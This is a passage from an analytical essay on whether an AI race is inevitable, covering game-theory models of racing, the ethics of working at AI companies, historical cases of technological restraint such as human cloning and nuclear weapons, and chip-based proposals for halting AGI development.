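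There are exceptions. When enmity and μ are both low, the race can be safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own. More teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because the best of five is more likely to be capable enough to win without taking risks.

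This finding isn't an argument against all inspections. A developer in a stag hunt needs to know whether its rival is holding back, while the danger in this model comes from knowing how close the rival is to winning. An inspector who reported only whether the rival was holding back would avoid most of the problem, though the two kinds of information may be hard to separate in practice.

The model also can't support the claim that AGI is inevitable, because it assumes that some team always builds the AI and gives no team the option to stop. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster affects every firm equally. Because enmity can't exceed 1, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a rival at maximum enmity. Most people would consider human extinction much worse than losing the race, and teams that agreed would take more care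 than the model predicts.

Real races may have many entrants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It also warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of several parties can act alone, so the least cautious decides for everyone. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one makes the mistake. Both this problem and the inevitability argument matter less while only a few developers can afford to compete at the frontier.

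*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants developed less safely when they fell behind in such a race. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' picture of close rivals cutting corners. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game. In each round, a company that develops safely advances one step, and a company that develops unsafely advances one and a half. If both are safe, they earn 1 each, and if both are unsafe, they earn 2 each, so neither has a reason to be careful within a single round. The penalty comes later, as a growing risk of a setback for the company that developed unsafely. This resembles a commercial race in which the maker of a failed product bears the loss, but it is a poor guide to a race in which one company's accident could kill everyone.

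### The United States and China

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the best-known argument against racing China. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, as supporters of a race assume. It then argues that these assumptions make the race self-defeating.

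If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have good reason to attack the data centres before the system was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be an existential threat to its makers if they lost control of it. The few people who controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so winning the race could end democracy in the United States.

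Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a race is worth 1 to each, a state that races alone gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If q is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so a state should hold back whenever q is more than about 11%. They don't give this figure, but it shows why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

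They also describe how a state could rationally race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance as being as bad as extinction, they will go ahead. They would hold back if they thought China less than 10% likely to build it. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A government that races because it fears a rival will build superintelligence may therefore make that outcome more likely.

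This argument is much stronger for superintelligence than for AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state might gain from AGI gradually, by spreading it through the economy, and that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Two governments could agree never to build superintelligence and still compete hard over AGI. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, that agreement would be difficult to keep.

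*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a state must fear catastrophe before it will pause. In the paper's model, a state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe does harm C to each state. The thresholds below come from the paper's formulas for two states that are level in the race.

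| Conditions | A mutual pause becomes stable when C is above | Pausing is best even if the rival races when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, outcome fairly predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner gains less, outcome fairly predictable | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race below the first threshold and are in a stag hunt between the two thresholds. A state that considers catastrophe five times as bad as a safe win is good would therefore be in a stag hunt in the first and third rows, and in the second row it would pause whatever the other state did.

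A clear lead for one state creates a different problem. If the leader would win 90% of the time with both sides equally careful, and the other conditions match the first row, the leader prefers to pause once C is above about 1, but the follower keeps racing against a paused leader until C is above about 3.7. Between those values, the leader's pause gives the follower its best opportunity to win.

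The model underestimates how much a state would give up by pausing. In the model, a state that pauses still develops superintelligence, with full precautions, and can still win. A ban on building superintelligence would require the leader to give up much more. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control of AI is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the safety summit in Britain that year. Most of this evidence is Western, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The evidence about China is thin. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but the chief executive of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. In a November 2026 essay,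 Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires very little of either side, so it shows some shared concern but not that either side is willing to give up a lead.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have published on both sides of the question. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, present the race as a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which cooperation is harder. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. On present evidence, the race between the American and Chinese governments could be either kind of game. Which it is may depend less on how dangerous superintelligence is than on how dangerous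 Xi and the American president believe it is.

### From "someone will" to "so I may"

Suppose somebody will build AGI whatever one company or engineer does. Many people take this as permission to join in. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined that excuse in 1975 in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which appeared in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons, admitting that it would be better if nobody did the research but saying, correctly, that someone else will do it otherwise. Glover notes that because somebody can always be found to work even as a hired killer, this excuse, if accepted, would justify almost any wicked job.

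Glover distinguishes the excuse that someone else will do it from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He answers the second with a story. A hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. Uneasy about the harm, they return a week later and each take one bean from every plate. This time no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each person is responsible for a share of a harm that many people cause together, even when the share is too small to notice. On this principle, a company that adds 1% to the world's risk of catastrophe can't excuse itself by saying that 1% is small.

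The weapons scientist's excuse is harder to answer, because if a replacement would do the same work, the scientist adds nothing to the harm. Glover, who judges acts by their consequences, replies that taking the job usually has other consequences. The scientist could have done something useful instead. Taking the job also makes such work more respectable among colleagues, while refusing it on principle makes the work slightly less respectable and lets the scientist criticise it without looking like a hypocrite. People who work for years on something they think is wrong also tend to become less honest in other matters.

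Small effects can also build on one another, in what Glover calls spirals. When people sell a currency because others are selling, each sale adds to the panic. Similarly, each researcher who stays at an AI company because others are staying could make it easier for the next one to stay.

Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good than harm by taking the job.

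Many people object that some things are wrong to do even if they will happen anyway. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar idea with the story of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if the traveller shoots one. Williams argued that the right choice isn't obvious, because a person's integrity matters, but he didn't say that the traveller must refuse.

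Glover replies that refusing, when nineteen people will die as a result, puts too high a value on keeping one's own hands clean. He also suspects that we confuse admiring people who refuse with thinking that refusal is right. His reply is good in this case, where the nineteen deaths are certain. It is weaker against an AI developer, whose claim to be saving lives depends on a long chain of guesses about what rivals would do.

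Glover thinks that someone who stops pushing a car is unfair to the others because they have to push harder, while someone who doesn't vote puts no extra burden on anyone. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), notes for an ethics course, replies that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when nobody is worse off. On either view, an AI company that races while others hold back is unfair to them, because it burdens them with a choice between taking more risk and losing the race.

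### Whether a careful company lowers the risk

AI companies usually go further than Glover's scientist and claim that their participation makes things better. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that Anthropic set out to start a "Race to the Top" on safety. By this he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, rather than building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

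His main example is recruitment. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes total risk is lower than it would be without Anthropic.

Amodei also admits that there is "a real tension". A leading company has more influence over the others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". His claim therefore depends on which effect is larger, and a simple example shows how easily that could change.

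Suppose two companies each have a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe if they build superintelligence first. A third, more careful company joins with a 10% risk, and all three are equally likely to finish first. The total risk falls from 25% to 20%. If the two rivals also copy some of the newcomer's safety practices and bring their risk down to 20%, the total falls to about 17%. But if the extra competition makes them hurry and their risk rises above 32.5%, the total is higher than before the third company joined, because its effect on its rivals outweighs its own lower risk.

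Theory gives some reason to expect that an additional competitor makes the others hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with public capabilities and the values in the table above, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. But every team in that model has the same attitude to risk, so it leaves out the case of an unusually careful team.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how fast competing laboratories develop AI. In the model, three racing laboratories get through the takeoff period in 18 months, whereas a common rule on research shares would stretch it to 69 months. Gan separates two causes of racing, the contest to arrive first and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The contest accounts for about 65% of the extra danger from racing when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is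 75%, and about 44% when that chance is 25%. Adding laboratories makes each one race harder, provided the danger from the industry as a whole doesn't otherwise depend on their number.

Gan also found that safety audits without a speed limit, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, don't slow the race in the model, because each laboratory still gains as much by going faster. This is a problem for the race to the top, since competition may most easily spread practices that take little time, and a company that slows down alone helps its rivals without giving them a reason to follow. The model's figures are illustrative and shouldn't be read as forecasts, but the distinction between safer methods and slower progress doesn't depend on them.

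Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. But The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. A promise to stop would be the most important practice for rivals to copy, and without the formal pledge they have only Amodei's statement to rely on.

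### Whether careful people should leave

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Key staff who stayed agreed publicly that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, wrote that many of his former colleagues believe they must either stop and let "less conscientious people take their place" or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

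On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, urged them to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicts with the aim of shipping the next model. He rejected both the argument that America must build advanced AI before China does and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally, because he thinks no country or company is ready to build it safely. He also admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, which is close to the corruption Glover warned the weapons scientist about.

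Bengio granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that insiders have. His advice is most convincing for people whose work makes models more capable, since their leaving would slow a company at least a little. It is least convincing for people who test models or look for dangerous behaviour, because if a less careful person takes over that work, the company may go just as fast and be less safe. Bengio also has an interest in people leaving, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds what it calls safe-by-design AI and wants to hire such people. That doesn't make him wrong, and LawZero gives those who leave somewhere useful to go, which is one of the side effects that Glover thought could outweigh the excuse.

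The events of that autumn suggest that leaving can have large side effects. Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's announcement, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, though company heads' calls for a slowdown added to it. Benton wrote his own account earlier than planned because of it. Coxon was not famous, so Glover may have been wrong to assume that an ordinary scientist's refusal goes unnoticed. But resignations will probably attract much less attention once they are common.

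### What would settle the matter

Researchers could measure several things that bear on the dispute, even though nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. One is how much sooner rivals released models, or how much more they spent, because of what Anthropic did. Internal plans from before and after a competitor's launch would be better evidence of this than public statements. Another is which safety practices spread from one company to the rest, when they spread, and whether they reduced the number or seriousness of incidents. Amodei's recruitment story would be easy to check by asking the candidates and the companies they turned down.

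For individuals, whether the excuse is true depends on what happens after a careful person leaves a post. A company could record how long the post stays empty, what the successor does differently and whether any project slows down. The excuse that someone else will do it is at least true if posts fill within weeks and the work continues unchanged, but not if a project loses six months.

A delay by the leading company would be the most useful test of whether one company's restraint slows the others. If its rivals then slow down too, the leader has been setting the pace and could give everyone more time by holding back. If they keep their speed and overtake it, holding back alone gains very little time, and a company that wants to justify taking part has to argue that it makes the others more careful.

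## Technologies that were held back, and some that were not

No leading AI company has yet paused to see whether its rivals would follow, but people have tried to hold back many other technologies, with mixed results. Those attempts test an assumption behind much talk of inevitability, that useful technologies always get built. Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel expressed it in 1998 when he said, "Whatever can be done, will be done." Karpf quotes Grove to disagree with him in *the myth of technological inevitability*.

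### What counts as restraint

Writers who collect examples of technological restraint define it differently. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines it as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from the research group AI Impacts, more narrowly counts cases where someone had reason to expect substantial gains from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would fall mainly on others. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) more broadly includes any valuable technology whose research or uptake is drastically slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics.

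These definitions cover four outcomes, which have different consequences for the inevitability argument.

| Outcome | Example | Does it count against "someone will build it"? |
|---|---|---|
| Never built | A cloned human being | Yes, so far |
| Delayed | Some genetic experiments in the 1970s | Only against claims about timing |
| Built but not used | Nuclear weapons in war since 1945 | No |
| Built by few | Nuclear weapons | No, but it counts against "everyone who can will" |

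The argument holds if even one builder develops AGI, so only a technology that nobody has built counts directly against it. Limiting AGI to a few builders would do little to address the fear that a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe.

### Cloned and edited children

Researchers at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and for several years enthusiasts insisted that a cloned human would follow. The physicist Richard Seed, who had announced plans to clone a human, wrote in 1998, "If I don't do it, someone else will." *WIRED* predicted on its February 2001 cover that someone would clone a human within 12 months. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning*, nobody has cloned a human.

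Technical difficulty only partly explains why human reproductive cloning has been held back. Greely (2020), in *'A real mystery'*, pointed out that scientists had known for nearly seven years that cloning a human embryo was possible, yet nobody had announced an effort to make a cloned baby.

The law isn't a full explanation either. Germany banned reproductive cloning in 1990, before Dolly, and Greece, Italy and France passed bans between 2002 and 2004, according to *Variations and voids*, a survey of national rules. But many countries never passed a ban, and the United States has no federal law on the subject. In March 2005 the United Nations adopted a declaration on human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Unlike a convention, it isn't legally binding, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee noted that its wording left room for very different interpretations.

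Karpf's explanation is that science doesn't depend on lone rebels. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A team trying the same with humans at an American university would have to lie to its ethics board and falsify its annual reviews. Every member would risk becoming unemployable for an experiment that would probably fail. Private investors don't usually pay for research that uncertain.

Barnett and colleagues admit that cloning looks like a genuine counterexample. They answer that it would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one human generation. They are right that this makes cloning a poor guide to AGI, which could give an advantage within months. But Seed's prediction didn't depend on a large advantage. It required only one willing team somewhere in the world, and disapproval, professional penalties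 and doubts about safety have so far prevented that.

Restraint has already failed once with heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with a tool called CRISPR to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison the following year.

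Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) describes a survey of 106 countries, 96 of which had laws, guidelines or other policies on such editing. Only 23 countries prohibited laboratory research on edited embryos, 11 explicitly permitted it, and most of the rest did not address it. Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue the genetic modification of humans, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

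He Jiankui's experiment shows that a small team may be enough to breach a restriction. The public learned of the work only after the twins were born. His prison sentence may have deterred others, and the harm didn't spread beyond the children involved. Punishment after the fact would be of little use against a technology whose first failure could be catastrophic.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

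In 1974 a group of prominent molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976 and had relaxed them substantially by 1979, as evidence grew that the hazards were smaller than scientists had feared. By then researchers had engineered bacteria to produce human insulin.

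In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe lists Asilomar as one of five precedents for restraint and credits it with helping the field advance more safely. It is a precedent for a short delay, since the broad pause lasted less than a year and the strictest rules about three years. The scientists gave up little, because the field was young, few companies depended on it and everyone expected the work to continue.

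AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) suggests that scientific communities have the most influence over a technology early on. Frontier AI is at a much later stage, and the paper suggests that a taboo would probably not work as well in AI, where many people have already invested their careers.

### Biological weapons

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but had no system of inspections.

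The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

This failure is worrying because the convention asked for relatively little. Sharpe notes that governments had no direct economic reason to want biological weapons and had more effective weapons available. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main parties, cheated on a huge scale anyway, and the overlap between weapons work and legitimate medical research made the cheating harder to prove. AGI would offer far greater rewards to a cheat. However, the convention had no inspections, so it provides little evidence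 about how a ban with them would have fared. It also created a norm strong enough that the Soviet government felt it had to hide what it was doing.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In answer to a further question, he raised the possible figure to 25 (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states, with about 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026.

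Maas estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Only about a quarter of those states have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

Several things kept the number down. Making the uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes large, specialised plants, which are hard to hide. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed most countries to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and American protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want their own. Kennedy's forecast may also have helped prevent what it predicted by giving governments a reason to act.

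Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite lesson. They argue that nuclear power is easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams can replace it, whereas nothing replaces a nuclear weapon, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Both accounts fit the facts. Restraint kept the number of nuclear states well below what Kennedy feared, but it didn't prevent the first bomb. The United States built that in about three years during a world war, partly for fear that Germany would build one first. For people worried about a single uncontrolled AGI, the first bomb is a closer comparison than the later spread of nuclear weapons to other countries.

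Sharpe also cites the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the 1967 treaty against nuclear weapons in orbit. Both bound rival superpowers, but the test ban only moved testing underground, and the arms race continued. The ban on weapons in orbit had the advantage that armed satellites are relatively easy to detect. Sharpe warns that the years from 1963 to 1975, when many of these agreements were made, may have been unusually favourable to cooperation.

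### Mirror life

Mirror life is a more recent test, and scientists have asked for restraint before anyone has created it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things almost always use only one. Their amino acids are left-handed, for example, and their sugars right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems, predators and most antibiotics are adapted to the ordinary forms, so such a bacterium might spread through people, crops and wild ecosystems with little to stop it.

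In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. *Danger in the mirror*, published in The Biologist, reports that some of these scientists had worked on creating mirror life themselves, and that several American funders have said they won't pay for such research. This was a change of direction, since the EU, the United States and China had funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019 (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

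Mirror life still doesn't exist as of November 2026. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years. Ireland found no research group known to be working on a mirror organism, but *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that some laboratories have said they aim to build a viable mirror cell.

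It is too early to call this a success, because nobody has yet had to give up something they were able to build. The sacrifice is also small. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), WHO sees few benefits in mirror organisms beyond scientific curiosity, and expects that chemists could make enough mirror molecules for medicine without them. Restraint will be harder if useful research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells makes the last step to a mirror organism easy. The UN's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that such progress could widen the range of people able to attempt it.

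Mirror life and AGI do share two problems. The first is deciding where research should stop. Some scientists want to prevent the creation of mirror ribosomes, the molecular machines that would build a mirror cell's proteins, while others are still debating which research to avoid. A ban on AGI would similarly have to cover some steps towards it. The second problem is that there may be no chance to correct a failure. Kalra and colleagues argue that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment, so rules that adapt after an accident would come too late. They recommend that the United States commit to not building mirror life even if it suspects that others are trying.

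### How AGI compares

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and several could change as the technologies develop.

| Technology | Economic value | Military value | Capable actors | Visibility of the work | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Low | Very low | Many laboratories | Low until a birth | Other fertility treatments |
| Heritable genome editing | Possibly high, but slow to arrive | Low | Many laboratories | Low until a birth | Embryo screening, for many inherited diseases |
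| Recombinant DNA in 1975 | High, but mostly in the future | Some | Few, then many | Fairly high in a small, open field | Few |
| Biological weapons | None | Moderate | Many states | Low, since medical research looks similar | Other weapons |
| Nuclear weapons | Low | Very high | Dozens of states | Fairly high, because of the plants | An ally's protection, in part |
| Mirror life | Low | Doubtful, since it may be uncontrollable | None yet | Low | Chemical synthesis |
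| AGI | Very high | Very high | A few companies now, perhaps many later | High for data centres, low for ideas | Narrow AI and human workers, in part |

AGI gets the top rating for economic value because it could do almost any desk job, and its owner could charge for the work directly. It has military value for the same reason, since it could also help with planning, intelligence and weapons research. None of the other technologies scores as high on both. Narrower AI tools are only a partial substitute, because they still need people to work with them.

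The small number of capable companies and the visibility of their data centres are more encouraging, but seeing a data centre doesn't reveal what it is being used for. AI Impacts points out that the construction of a nuclear power plant can be detected early, while a data centre training an AI may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine.

Maas wants people to take restraint seriously, but thinks AI lacks several features that made past technologies easier to abandon. States and companies more readily gave up projects that had a distant, uncertain payoff, no profitable uses along the way and a single institution in charge, or that the public disliked. Several AI companies compete with each other, and they earn money from each step towards AGI, whereas a team working on a nuclear-powered aircraft had no half-finished product to sell.

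### Whether the examples are a fair sample

A long list of examples of restraint doesn't show how common restraint is, because the people who compile such lists are looking for it. The lists of multiple inventions that determinists use have the same flaw but favor the opposite conclusion. Maas thinks history is biased against restraint, because everyone remembers the weapons that states built and hardly anyone remembers those they planned but never built. He mentions Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Historians also can't count decisions not to build something if nobody recorded them.

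Both biases are probably real, and nobody knows which is larger. A better study would choose its cases before looking at the outcomes, for instance by listing every weapon that one country's military proposed in a given decade and tracing what happened to each.

The lists also mix technologies that people deliberately held back with ones that were delayed or failed for other reasons. Maas includes the flying shuttle, which weavers could have used thousands of years before its introduction in 1733, and French hovertrains, which failed because of the conflicting interests of the country's elite. Early neural networks may have been delayed by decades because money and hardware went to other approaches to AI. These cases count against the idea that useful inventions appear as soon as they can, but they don't show that people can stop an invention on purpose. Maas says that concern about risks,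 treaties, reputation or public pressure drove the decision in only a few cases.

Grace concludes from accidental delays that economic forces are weaker than people think. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Her examples of deliberate delay include a US ban from the 1970s to the 2000s on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that causes about 500,000 deaths a year worldwide.

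Critics can still object that people gave up these technologies because they were worth little to anyone in a position to build them. AI Impacts chose its three main case studies partly to meet this objection:

- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, but opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments.
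- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and American safety rules raised construction costs about tenfold.
- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics boards rarely allow such trials.

The sums are large but uncertain. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value lost by resisting nuclear power at $1–10 billion a year, but the group's summary of the same research gives tens of billions in some cases. A bigger problem, and AI Impacts' main reason for doubt, is that it is unclear who would have received the money. A cooler climate benefits everyone, so no company can sell it, and Pfizer might have earned little extra from an earlier vaccine. AI developers can capture the value of their technology much more easily.

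The case studies are more useful for showing how restraint works. Regulators are blamed for approvals that go wrong but get little credit for those that go well, so they tend to refuse. Accidents such as Fukushima sustain opposition for decades. Restricting a technology's use can also slow its development, as happened with nuclear reactors after about 1970, when builders completed fewer and so learned less about how to build them cheaply. This effect may be weaker for AI, because a company can improve a model a good deal before releasing it.

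Norms can also break down suddenly. Geoengineering research was taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the norm in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. AI Impacts adds that even if AI were restrained as successfully as nuclear power, that might not be enough, because nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of reactors, while a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

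### What the record refutes

Grove's claim is false as a general rule. Seed's version, that some rogue will always do what respectable scientists refuse to do, has been wrong about cloning for over a quarter of a century. Valuable technologies have also been slowed before, contrary to the common view that this would be unheard of. Several of these delays lasted for decades, and Grace thinks many people who worry about AI treat a temporary delay as if it were worthless.

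No case here contradicts Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim that nobody can forgo a technology offering a quick and overwhelming advantage. In none of them did everyone decide against building a technology that would have given its builder such an advantage and let the builder keep it. As evidence, they cite Catholic monarchies that failed to control the printing press, British machine designs that smugglers took abroad despite an export ban, and American restrictions on encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s as the software spread over the internet. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in all three cases governments were trying to stop the spread of a technology that already existed. The atomic bomb is the main example of a decisive technology that had not yet been invented, and the governments best placed to build it were at war and made no serious attempt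 to agree not to.

AGI could resemble either encryption or nuclear weapons, depending on whether the model has already been trained. Anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy them almost as easily as encryption software. Training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium, since both need scarce equipment and conspicuous buildings.

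## What it would take to halt AGI development

Most plans for a halt start with computer chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones and only a few companies can make them. Algorithms are harder to control because they can be emailed across borders.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan, a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a looser scheme. He works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter, but he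 wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

### Why chips are the point of control

Scher and colleagues list several bottlenecks in the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips come from a process that probably only two or three plants can run. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

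Small groups can't easily do without large numbers of chips. Sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Working efficiently, they would perform 10^22 operations (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) in about a week and 10^24 in two years, but 10^27 would take 2,000 years. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^27 operations in about four months, but its size and electricity use would make it hard to hide.

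### Deciding what to ban

Both plans ban computation above a set amount, rather than AGI itself, because there is no accepted test for AGI and developers can't confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Ban on further training of existing models above | 10^23 FLOP | No separate limit, but it counts towards the total |
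| Ban on running a system faster than | No limit | 10^20 FLOP per second (roughly 100,000 H100s) |
| Official oversight begins at | 10^22 FLOP, with approval in advance | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second |
| Chips under special control | Any cluster above the power of 16 H100s | Any cluster above the power of about 1,000 H100s |

The two caps on training differ by a factor of a thousand because they have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. By 2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded their cap. People could keep using those models but couldn't train them much further.

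Aguirre set his cap on computation above what any system trained by March 2025 had used. The cap is meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he concedes that it probably won't prevent AGI unless it is quite low. To prevent AGI, he relies on licensing and liability. The developer of a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable would have to pay for any harm it did, even without being at fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A system that lacked one of those three properties could qualify for ordinary liability. Aguirre hopes this would persuade companies to build controllable tools instead. It might, but a company that expects AGI to earn trillions could take the risk, so his scheme is less certain to halt AGI than the treaty.

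### Finding the chips

Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it into a monitored facility. Each country would also have to update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their property, though they might have to house a small cluster in a larger data centre and use it remotely.

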